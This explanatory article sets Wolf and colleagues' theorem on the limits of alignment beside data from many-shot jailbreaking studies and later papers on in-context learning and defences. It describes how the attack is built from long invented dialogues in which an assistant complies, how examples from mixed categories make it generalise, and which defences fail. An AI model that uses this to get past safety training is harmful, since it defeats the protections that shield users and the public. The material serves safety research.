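# Wolf et al.'s limits-of-alignment theorem and the evidence from many-shot jailbreaking

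## What did Wolf and colleagues prove about long prompts?

The limits-of-alignment theorem is a 2023 mathematical result about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly in some way, there is a prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) that will bring that behaviour out. The prompt can be surprisingly short. A year later, Anthropic's study of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples, provided data to compare with the theorem.

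A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and answers by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, some of it abusive, false or dangerous. They then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what this safety training taught it to refuse. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the model still adapts its answers to the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, after a few English sentences with French translations, a model will continue translating.

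In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat jailbreaking as in-context learning of unwanted behavior and ask how long a prompt must be to produce it. The same team, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the company AI21 Labs, published the conference version under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024).

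### The score and the mixture

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB), starts from a function B that scores sentences on one behaviour, for instance politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If P is the model's probability distribution, its score after a prompt s is the average of B over the next sentences it might produce:

B_P(s) = E[B(s′)], with s′ sampled from P(· | s)

In these terms, safety training raises the model's unprompted score towards +1, while an attacker looks for a prompt s that lowers the score towards −1. The framework assumes that every sentence has a true score. Wolf and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, since real judgements depend on context and on how much text one looks at.

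The mixture assumption comes next. The model's distribution over whole texts is a weighted sum of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The prior weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The equation holds for whole texts rather than for each sentence separately, as if a biased coin picked one of two writers, a rude one with probability α and a polite one otherwise, who then wrote the entire text. A reader does not see the coin, but each sentence is evidence about who is writing.

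Bayes' rule tells the reader how to use that evidence. After a prompt s, the probability that the rude writer is at work is αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)). Dividing top and bottom by αP₋(s) gives the new weight of P₋:

w(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s))

The model then draws its next sentence from P₋ with weight w(s) and from P₊ with weight 1 − w(s), both conditioned on the prompt s. A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the whole model towards P₋, however small the initial weight α of P₋ was.

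The odds of P₋ against P₊ begin at α/(1 − α), and each sentence multiplies them by the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊. Distinguishability requires that, when the text is drawn from P₋, the logarithm of this ratio for the next sentence exceeds β on average, however long the text already is. (The average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. All logarithms here are natural.) So each sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds by about e^β or more on average.

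Suppose log 1/α = 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and every sentence contributes exactly β = 5, multiplying the odds of the ill-behaved component by about 148. That component still has less than 1% of the weight after three sentences, but it has half after four and more than 99% after five. The model seems safe for a while and then switches, so a graph of good behaviour against prompt length is a falling S-curve with its midpoint at (log 1/α)/β sentences.

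### Theorem 1 and its extensions

Theorem 1 has three conditions. The mixture must hold with α above zero, P₋ must be β-distinguishable from P₊ with β above zero, and P₋ must be bad regardless of what precedes: its score has to stay at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. Then for any margin ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, and a length of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

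sentences is sufficient.

Over texts of k sentences from P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than kβ, so it must exceed kβ for at least one such text. The proof uses that text as the prompt. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the model's score can differ from the score of P₋ by at most twice the weight left on P₊, which is at most 2((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s). Once P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, the difference is below ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the formula, though log 2 would suffice in place of log 4.

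With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 20 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 23.7, and the length is about 4.7 sentences. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences, while halving β would double the length. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues report possible values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β, and across those ranges the formula gives roughly one to seven sentences. They note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail, but the limit would have to be tight. At β = 5, the theorem applies to a model that accepts 1,000 sentences unless α is below about e^−5000.

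In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that bad prompts are common among texts from P₋, provided that the evidence per sentence does not vary too much. Proving that one exists would be of limited interest if they were very rare. If σ² bounds the variance of the evidence per sentence, a random text from P₋ works as a bad prompt with probability 1 − δ once its length exceeds both twice the length given by Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ). For 90% certainty, and with their estimates of σ/β between 0.35 and 1, the second requirement is about 5 to 40 sentences.

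They also relax the assumption that each sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence. The evidence per sentence can shrink in proportion to 1/n^η after n sentences, with η below 1, and the total still grows without limit. A longer prompt is then needed to guarantee the result. With η = ½, the square of the earlier length is enough, so 4.7 sentences become about 22.

The other theorems extend the argument to common defences and settings. Theorems 2 and 3 need extra conditions on how the two components differ. In Theorem 2, a developer puts an aligning prompt before the user's text, and the sufficient attack length grows linearly with the length of that prompt. In Theorem 3, the attack is spread over a conversation, and the user has to write more in total because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. In Theorem 4, the system samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved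 one, and the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences.

### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tried their construction on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They took the behaviours from a collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), which has 500 good and 500 bad statements for each of more than 100 behaviours. They mainly tested "agreeableness", with "anti-immigration" as a second case.

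No one knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so the experiments use stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on bad statements until it produced such statements unprompted, then used it as P₋ and the original chat model as P₊. They had the fine-tuned model write prompts of increasing length and measured how much the two models' next-word predictions diverged. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20, which they take as a possible value of β.

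In a second experiment, they looked for the switch. If the theory is right, the divergence between P₋ and the full model should start near log 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence, and flatten out at zero. The measured divergence fell towards zero, and a straight line fitted over the first three sentences gave (log 1/α)/β = 3, an estimated length of about three sentences. To check behaviour, they took ten prompts from the bad stand-in, sampled 32 answers from the chat model after each sentence, and labelled each answer good or bad by hand, based on its first sentence. The share of good answers dropped at a similar length. With an aligning prompt in front, the drop came about one sentence later, consistent with Theorem 2.

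The match is encouraging, but the two experiments used different versions of the bad stand-in. The training data separated the bad statements with line breaks in the first experiment, and with the special markers that Llama's chat format puts around a user's turn in the second. Wolf and colleagues explain that the chat model resisted with line breaks, which made it usable as P₊, but did not resist with turn markers.

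That resistance is a problem for the theory. If P contains P₋ with weight α, then P gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so their total divergence over a text cannot exceed log 1/α. At 20 per sentence, the total reaches 40 by the second sentence, above the reported range of 18 to 30. The line-break stand-in clearly behaved badly, but it cannot have been a component of the chat model with anything close to that prior weight. The mixture assumption may hold for bad text in one format and fail for equally bad text in another, and the theorem doesn't predict which formats it will hold for.

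The team also ran the second experiment on Llama 2 13B before its safety training. That model produced bad answers after a single sentence, and its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. The team therefore conjectures that RLHF lowers α but raises β. Bad behaviour would become rarer but also more distinct from everything else, so each bad sentence in a prompt would carry more evidence, which would offset part of the benefit of a smaller α. They suggest this might help explain why Perez and colleagues found that some undesired behaviours grew with more RLHF. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, and the comparison supports it only weakly, because the pretrained model got the line-break prompts and the chat model got the turn markers, so the format changed along with the training.

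### How much the assumptions carry

Theorem 1 requires the bad component, P₋, to be bad after every prompt. One critic read the condition as asking for just one prompt after which P₋ is bad, and proposed a counterexample that they later withdrew. The example is a model with three sentences, A, B and C, of which only C is bad. With no prompt, it produces A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. After any prompt, it produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. This model can be split into a component that always produces A and another, with weight 0.2, that opens with C and produces B from then on. The two components never produce the same sentence, so they are distinguishable for any β, and the second is as bad as possible at the start. No prompt can make C more likely, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the second component is harmless after any prompt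 and so doesn't meet the condition on P₋.

Read correctly, the theorem is open to a different objection, that its conclusion is nearly contained in its premises. It assumes that the model has a component that behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that sentences from this component always add evidence for it. It is no surprise that enough of these sentences will make the component dominate. The rest of the proof applies Bayes' rule and works out how long the prompt must be.

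The complaint applies most strongly to models that don't satisfy the assumption. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and make each new sentence bad with probability α, independently of everything before. Bad sentences would always be possible and easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt of any length would change their probability. This can happen because the model is not a mixture of the required kind. If it had a component with weight α that always wrote bad sentences, a run of n bad sentences would have probability at least α for every n. The actual probability is αⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the model cannot contain an always-bad component of any positive weight.

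No useful language model ignores its prompt entirely, but a model might give less weight to part of the prompt, or treat it as a text in which the speaker can change from one sentence to the next. In the second case, a long run of bad sentences is weaker evidence about what follows, because a new speaker may take over at any point.

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture in their Appendix A. They argue that a model's probabilities reflect its training text, which came from many sources, some ruder than others. One can therefore always write P as a weighted sum over sources and group the sources into a worse-behaved set and a better-behaved one. They stress that the mixture applies to whole texts, which lets the context affect the weights so strongly, as it does in real models.

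This answers only part of the objection. A split into a worse and a better component always exists, but Theorem 1 requires the worse one to be bad after every prompt, and grouping sources does not guarantee that. Even an abusive web forum contains polite threads, and a model of that forum would continue a polite thread politely. The explanation based on sources also fits a freshly pretrained model better than one changed by RLHF, and the theorem is mainly meant for RLHF-trained models.

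Wolf and colleagues also found that a simple classifier reading the internal representations of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama models can separate good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This is good evidence that the models represent the difference. Wolf and colleagues use the separation to derive an approximate mixture for the probabilities of the next token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. But splitting the next token's probabilities does not establish a component that stays bad over a whole text, and the prompt-ignoring model would pass a test on single sentences just as well.

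In the abstract, Wolf and colleagues write that "within the limits of this framework" their result covers "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". The qualification, which was missing from an earlier version, matters because a positive probability is not enough. A model that ignores its prompt may have a positive probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem requires the model to contain a component that behaves badly in every context and remains distinguishable throughout. The abstract also describes the probability of bad behaviour as rising with the length of the prompt, but the theorem concerns prompts made of the right sentences, and a long text typical of P₊ would make bad behaviour less likely. Wolf and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any alignment process that weakens a behaviour without removing it "is not safe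 against adversarial prompting attacks". This follows only if the process also leaves the mixture intact, which Theorem 1 assumes.

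## What did the many-shot jailbreaking study find, and does it match the prediction?

The proof of Theorem 1 builds its prompt from bad sentences, adding more until the ill-behaved component P₋ dominates. Many-shot jailbreaking similarly fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, followed by the real request. Each invented question and answer is a shot. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how the attack improves as the number of shots grows.

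Anthropic published the study in April 2024, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The attack had only recently become practical. According to Anthropic's short summary of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models. The main models in the study date from 2023, so its success rates describe only that generation.

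### From five shots to 256

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of bad behaviour. They made harmful requests in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. They asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, taken from the same collection by Perez and colleagues that Wolf's team used. They also asked ordinary questions to see whether the model would reply with insults. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time.

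With four shots, Claude 2.0 answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in every category. With 32 shots it answered between 4% and 18%, depending on the category. With 205 shots it answered 39% of the violent or hateful requests, 57% of those about illegal or regulated goods, 68% of the discriminatory ones and 73% of the deceptive ones. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

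In the Claude 2.0 results, the number of shots the attack needed depended on the type of request. The success rate for insults passed 50% at about 8 shots but needed 256 to pass 90%, while the rate for violent requests was still well below 50% at 205. Anil and colleagues slightly oversimplify these results when they report no success at 5 shots and consistent success at 256. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all came close to 100% at around 128 shots. A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark.

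### The power law

Success rates reveal little while they are close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful answers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives them. It can fall a long way before the model produces a single harmful answer. On every task, the average NLL after n shots followed a power law:

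NLL(n) = C·n^(−a) + K

K is a floor that more shots cannot lower. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. The line's intercept, log C, measures resistance with few shots, and the exponent a is its steepness. (The study writes this exponent as α, but it is unrelated to the prior weight α in Wolf's theorem.) With K = 0 and a = 0.5, for example, halving the NLL takes four times as many shots.

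The same form appeared in six sets of harmless questions, on subjects such as trivia and common sense, where the examples showed correct answers. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples. The exponent grew with model size, so larger models needed fewer shots. But in an older family of models, the floor changed with size and the exponent did not on two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

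### Training raised the curve without flattening it

Anil and colleagues then measured how safety training changed the power law. Both supervised learning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. The model became less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples helped the attacker as much as before on the logarithmic scale.

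Training against the attack itself gave the same result. The team fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to attacks of up to ten shots, then tested it on attacks of up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. In Anthropic's words, fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Reinforcement learning did no better.

The delay can still be long. If K is zero, an attacker needs (C/L)^(1/a) shots to bring the NLL down to a level L. Raising the intercept, log C, by one multiplies the number of shots by e^(1/a), or about 7.4 if a is 0.5. Anil and colleagues therefore say that this kind of training might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they have doubts, because combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again, which reduces the number of shots needed by a similar factor.

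Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. With 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, and putting 20 examples of refusals in front lowered that rate only to 54%. Adding a short warning before the attack and a reminder after it lowered the rate to 2%, and the warning also kept the rate low for shorter attacks. The study did not measure how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

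### Where the theory and the data agree

Anil and colleagues mention the theorem in one sentence, in their section on related work. They say it holds "under the assumption that LLMs do Bayesian inference over their context", and shows that a long enough prompt can then elicit any behaviour the model is capable of. They describe that assumption fairly but leave out the requirement that P₋ stay bad after every prompt. They do not present their experiments as a test of the theorem, and in an appendix they say they hope others will develop "a predictive theory for why MSJ works" (MSJ is many-shot jailbreaking). The June 2024 text by Wolf and colleagues does not cite the many-shot study.

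The results agree with the prediction in direction, since more bad examples produced more bad behaviour in models from four developers. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) concludes from this variety that the weakness is general to large models with long context windows, whatever their training or prompt format. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) found the same pattern in a much simpler system, a transformer that predicts the values of polynomials and was fine-tuned to cap its answers at a threshold. The more uncapped examples its prompt contained, the more often it exceeded the cap.

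This agreement is weak support for the theorem, since any account in which models imitate their prompts would predict it. The training results are more specific evidence. According to Theorem 1, safety training that lowers α without removing P₋ only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, and this happened at every length the study tested.

The effect of the choice of examples also fits a Bayesian reading. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but a mixture of examples from all the other categories did. Someone guessing what kind of assistant wrote the dialogue could attribute the discrimination examples to one that is only prejudiced, whereas the mixture suggests one that will answer anything. Expressing this distinction takes more than two components, which the framework allows.

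The results of the two prompt-based defences only partly fit Theorem 2, which says that aligning text delays an attack roughly in proportion to the text's length. Twenty refusals did little against 205 harmful answers, as one would expect. But the warning was shorter than the refusals and worked far better. This fits the theorem only if a few sentences of warning carry much more evidence than the same amount of refusal, and the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

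### Too many shots, and too slow a fall

The first mismatch is that the attack needed a much longer prompt than predicted. With the values that Wolf and colleagues report for Llama models, Theorem 1 gives a sufficient length of one to seven sentences. Claude 2.0 needed about 128 shots to answer half of the deceptive requests, and a shot can contain several paragraphs. If log 1/α is between 18 and 30, a midpoint at 128 shots means that each shot adds only 0.14 to 0.23 to the log odds, compared with 5 to 20 per sentence in the Llama estimates. An attack could succeed with a shorter prompt than the theorem gives without contradicting it, but needing a far longer one casts doubt on the estimates or the assumptions.

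Some of the gap may come from comparing different models and different behaviours, since giving detailed help with a crime is not the same as expressing disagreeable opinions. The theorem also applies to text drawn from the target model's own P₋, whereas another model wrote most of the study's examples, and the team then shuffled them. Such examples may be much weaker evidence for P₋. Insults come closest to the theoretical range, reaching a 50% success rate at about 8 shots.

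The shape of the curve is harder to explain away. If harmful answers come from P₋, their average NLL under the full model is the NLL that P₋ itself would give them plus the divergence between P₋ and the model. The first part corresponds to the floor K, and the second to the part that falls with more shots. For the prompts in their proof, Wolf and colleagues show that the divergence after n sentences is below

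log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn))

With log 1/α = 20 and β = 5, this bound is 20 with no prompt, 10 after two sentences, 0.69 after four and 0.00005 after six. It falls linearly until the switch and exponentially afterwards. Wolf and colleagues wrote in the slides for their 2024 conference talk that "Longer prompts can misalign (exponentially) more easily". By contrast, a power law with exponent 0.5 needs 100 times as many shots for each tenfold drop. However small β is, a power law will eventually lie above this bound, so the two cannot both hold for prompts of unlimited length.

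The limit of log 1/α on the total divergence, which the Llama stand-in exceeded, causes a related difficulty whatever the value of β. The terms of a power law with an exponent of 1 or less add up to infinity, so their total eventually exceeds any finite limit. With C = 1 and a = 0.5, for instance, the total passes 20 after about 115 shots. Such a curve would have to bend downwards at some point, or the examples would have to come from something other than a component of the model.

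### What if each shot adds less evidence than the last?

One possible fix is to use the relaxed condition, in which the evidence per sentence shrinks as β/n^η. Wolf and colleagues cover only η below 1, where the bound still falls faster than any power law. Neither paper works out the boundary case, η = 1, but the calculation is easy.

The evidence from n sentences is then β(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is roughly β log n. It still grows without limit, though very slowly. The odds of P₋ against P₊ become about α·n^β, and the bound on the divergence becomes

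log(1 + n^(−β)/α)

Once n^β is well above 1/α, this is approximately n^(−β)/α, a power law with exponent β and intercept log 1/α. The prompt length needed to come within ε of P₋'s score is (1/(αε))^(1/β), up to a constant factor.

With the same log 1/α = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1 as before, the length is about 90 sentences instead of 4.7. Training that makes α a thousand times smaller now makes the prompt four times as long, instead of adding 1.4 sentences. Each unit added to log 1/α multiplies the length by e^(1/β), which matches the study's remark that raising the intercept exponentially increases the number of shots needed.

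The success rates on deceptive requests also favour the boundary case. Suppose P₋ always answers such a request and P₊ never does, so that the success rate equals the weight of P₋. The table compares the measured rates with two curves, both chosen to pass through the measurements at 16 and 205 shots.

| Shots | Measured success | Constant evidence per shot | Evidence shrinking as 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
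| 1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 13.9% | 32.4% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

The curve with shrinking evidence has β of about 1.5 and α of about 0.001, and stays within six percentage points of the data. The curve with constant evidence starts too high and then is off by up to 23 points.

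If this reading is right, the exponent of the power law is β. The data would then support Wolf et al.'s conjecture that RLHF lowers α, but count against their conjecture that it also raises β, because safety training did not change the exponent.

For text that really comes from P₋, however, this repair contradicts the assumption behind the fitted curve, that one component always complies and the other never does. If the evidence in each bad sentence shrinks towards zero, P₊ must be producing bad sentences almost as readily as P₋. By Pinsker's inequality, when the average evidence per shot is x, the two components' chances of giving a harmful answer can differ by at most √(x/2). After 100 shots, with β at 1.5, that limit is about 9 percentage points. The supposedly well-behaved component would itself have turned bad during the prompt, so the switch between components would no longer explain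 much.

The gradual rise could instead come from averaging over requests that each have their own α, with the evidence per shot held constant. Each request would switch sharply, but at a different number of shots. Some deceptive requests would have to switch before 16 shots and others after 205, so log 1/α would have to vary by a factor of about 13 within that category. Success rates for individual requests would show whether this happens, but the study reports only averages.

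Anil and colleagues sketch a different explanation, without competing components. In their toy model, one part of the network averages information from all the shots and uses the average to answer the final question. The average becomes less noisy as shots accumulate, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of shots. This gives a power law with an exponent of 1 for both harmful and harmless tasks. The toy model does not explain why measured exponents differ between models, and they left testing the mechanism in real models to future work.

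## Do later experiments support the theory's explanation?

If a long prompt works by accumulating evidence for the ill-behaved component P₋, then Bayes' rule should predict how quickly bad answers become likely as shots are added. Fitting the predicted curve to data should also show the prior weight and how much evidence each shot adds. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived such a curve and fitted it to real models in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024).

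### A curve from Bayes' rule

Suppose all the shots show one behaviour. One component of the model matches that behaviour and gives each further example of it probability p, while the rest of the model gives it a lower probability q. The matching component starts with prior ρ. After n shots, the probability of another such example is

P(n) = (ρ·p^(κn+1) + (1 − ρ)·q^(κn+1)) / (ρ·p^(κn) + (1 − ρ)·q^(κn))

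This is an average of p and q, weighted by how likely each component is after the shots. When the behaviour is bad, ρ corresponds to Wolf's α. Each shot multiplies the odds of the matching component by (p/q)^κ, so κ·log(p/q) corresponds to β and is the same for every shot.

The efficiency κ is the number of full Bayesian updates that one shot counts as. (Arora and colleagues call it K, which is unrelated to the floor K of the power law.) Their derivation treats every shot as the same single symbol. Real shots contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others, so κ is included to account for these differences. With ρ = 0.001, p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, for example, the matching component has half the weight after 60 shots. Doubling κ would halve the number of shots needed.

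Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on text from five artificial sources, where the mixture assumption holds by construction. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which was correct. They then tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on questions from two reasoning benchmarks, three of the personality sets by Perez and colleagues, and HarmBench. For each set, they filled the context window with shots and recorded the probability of the demonstrated answer after each shot.

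The table compares the Bayesian law with three alternatives. The bounded power law, which Anil and colleagues also proposed, levels off at both small and large numbers of shots. The logistic is an S-curve in the logarithm of the number of shots. Each error is the root-mean-square error divided by the average measured probability.

| Law | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
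|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

On the real models, the four laws had similar errors, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Error varied far more between models than between laws. The Bayesian law's error, for example, was 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.29 for Gemma 2B. The Bayesian law clearly outperformed the others only when predicting the rest of a curve from the first few shots on the artificial data.

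The tie is a little surprising, since constant evidence per shot should make the NLL fall exponentially towards its floor, and Anil and colleagues had found a power law. But Arora and colleagues measured errors on probabilities, and near the floor a gap of 0.01 in the NLL changes the probability by only 1%. The error is therefore hardly affected by the range where the two laws differ most. The logistic also loosely resembles the S-curve that the weight of P₋ follows if the evidence shrinks as 1/n, but Arora and colleagues fitted it to the NLL and chose it only because it levels off at both ends. Still, these fits give little reason to prefer constant evidence over shrinking evidence, or either over a curve not derived from any theory.

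Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other laws fit equally well. They are less cautious about Anil and colleagues' toy model, arguing that it cannot be the real mechanism because it predicts a pure power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit better. The difference in fit is small (0.164 versus 0.168), so it only weakly supports their argument.

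Arora and colleagues' most relevant result for Wolf's theory compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower fitted prior on the harmful requests and on all three personality sets, but with enough shots the weight of the unsafe behaviour still rose to nearly one. They conclude that tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the behaviour, which agrees with Wolf's conjecture that safety training lowers α. This interpretation is only as reliable as the fitted law, and it rests on one pair of models.

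Arora and colleagues' experiments on artificial data also suggest that the amount and kind of training matter. Enough fine-tuning on one source pushed the priors of the other four close to zero, and larger models needed more fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation, a preference-based method, changed what the models had learned about every source, including the favoured one, and made all four laws fit worse. They suggest that real instruction tuning may leave what a model has learned about each source unchanged because it uses far less computing power than pretraining.

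### A direct test of Bayesian learning

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concludes that it is not. The paper tests for the martingale property, which coin flips can illustrate. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips. If it is a Bayesian that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant, it must give the 51st and the 100th the same chance of heads. If it then generates flips 51 to 99 itself, its forecast for the 100th can change in any single run, but the average over many runs must stay the same, because the model has learned nothing new about the coin.

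Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they wrote 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more common when they wrote 100 more. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on simple sentences about patients' symptoms. In the coin experiment, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with additional flips than a Bayesian's would, as one would expect if later examples counted for less than earlier ones.

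This is a much bigger problem for Arora's law, which treats the shots as interchangeable, than for Theorem 1. If a probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a mixture, it obeys Bayes' rule for that mixture, and Wolf's P₋ and P₊ may both depend on the order of sentences. A model could therefore fail the coin test and still satisfy the mixture assumption. Falck and colleagues also deliberately used small synthetic datasets, and a drift in simulated coin flips may not carry over to dialogues full of harmful answers.

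### Training that flattened the curve

The 2024 study found that safety training raised the intercept of the power law but did not change its exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery got a different result. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. Half of the attacks used made-up labels for the two speakers instead of the special markers of Llama's chat format, because an attacker has to use such labels if the company running the model strips the real markers from users' text.

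They then plotted the NLL per token against the number of shots, up to 48, on log-log axes. On insults, the slope went from −0.013 per doubling of the shots to +0.001. On two sets of harmful requests that the training had not used, it ended at +0.010 and +0.002. It stayed clearly negative, at −0.011, only on the set that had supplied training examples.

The answers also improved. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the share of acceptable replies to the longest insult prompts rose from 4% to 100%. On the three sets of harmful requests, it rose from between 56% and 79% to at least 96%. The fine-tuned model was as good as before at learning a parity task from examples, which is some evidence that the jailbreak can be removed without damaging in-context learning, though this was only one task. In ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often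 as the fine-tuned model's.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the made-up labels, and say that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues tested on attacks up to three times as long as those they trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on up to 48, so their model faced new requests but no attacks longer than those in its training.

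If the exponent is β, as it is when the evidence each example adds shrinks as 1/n, a flatter slope means a smaller β. Safety training could then lower β as well as α, contrary to Wolf's conjecture that it raises β. A slope above zero is harder for the theory to explain. On prompts with such a slope, more bad examples made the bad answer slightly less likely, so the examples no longer acted as evidence for P₋. Presumably, the training had made a refusal the natural continuation of a long run of such examples.

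None of this refutes Theorem 1, which concerns a model with fixed weights. Fine-tuning produces a new model with its own components and its own values of α and β. If that model still meets the theorem's assumptions, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, though that prompt might look nothing like the attacks in the experiment. But the model may no longer meet them, because fine-tuning may have left no component that behaves badly after every prompt. Tests with a few fixed sets of attacks cannot distinguish between these two cases.

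It is uncertain how far the flat curves extend. For the set whose slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at around 2⁸, or 256, shots, taking an NLL of about 1 per token as the danger point. With the published intercept of 0.10 and slope of −0.011, the fitted line reaches that point at about 550 shots. The stated uncertainty of ±0.002 in the slope alone gives a range of roughly 200 to 2,200 shots.

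The theory itself gives a reason for caution about the flat sets. If the well-behaved component has a small chance q of giving the bad answer, that chance hides the growth of P₋ until P₋ adds more than q does to the probability of that answer. With log 1/α = 20, evidence of 0.2 per shot, p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the NLL of the bad answer falls by only 0.015 over the first 48 shots, but by 5.5 over the first 100. Ackerman and Panickssery concede that the slope might change beyond the lengths they tested, but note that Anil and colleagues saw no such change over hundreds of shots. The models in that earlier work, however, had not gone through this training.

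### When length matters more than content

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that an attack's success depended more on the length of the prompt than on how harmful its contents were, though over some ranges longer prompts did worse. This conflicts with the evidence account, which predicts that bad text helps an attacker and harmless text does not. The researchers tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 harmful requests that the models refused when asked plainly. They varied the number, topic and harmfulness of the examples, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

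The theory predicts neither result. Harmless text should be at least as probable under P₊ as under P₋, so adding more of it should not help the attack. Adding more text typical of P₋ should not weaken the attack.

The theory could explain at most part of the effect by treating the examples as evidence of an assistant that never refuses. A long dialogue in which an assistant answers every question, however innocent, might suggest such an assistant. Kim and colleagues propose something similar, a general tendency to respond whatever the content. This explanation only applies to text that shows an assistant answering questions, and they also found the effect with other kinds of text.

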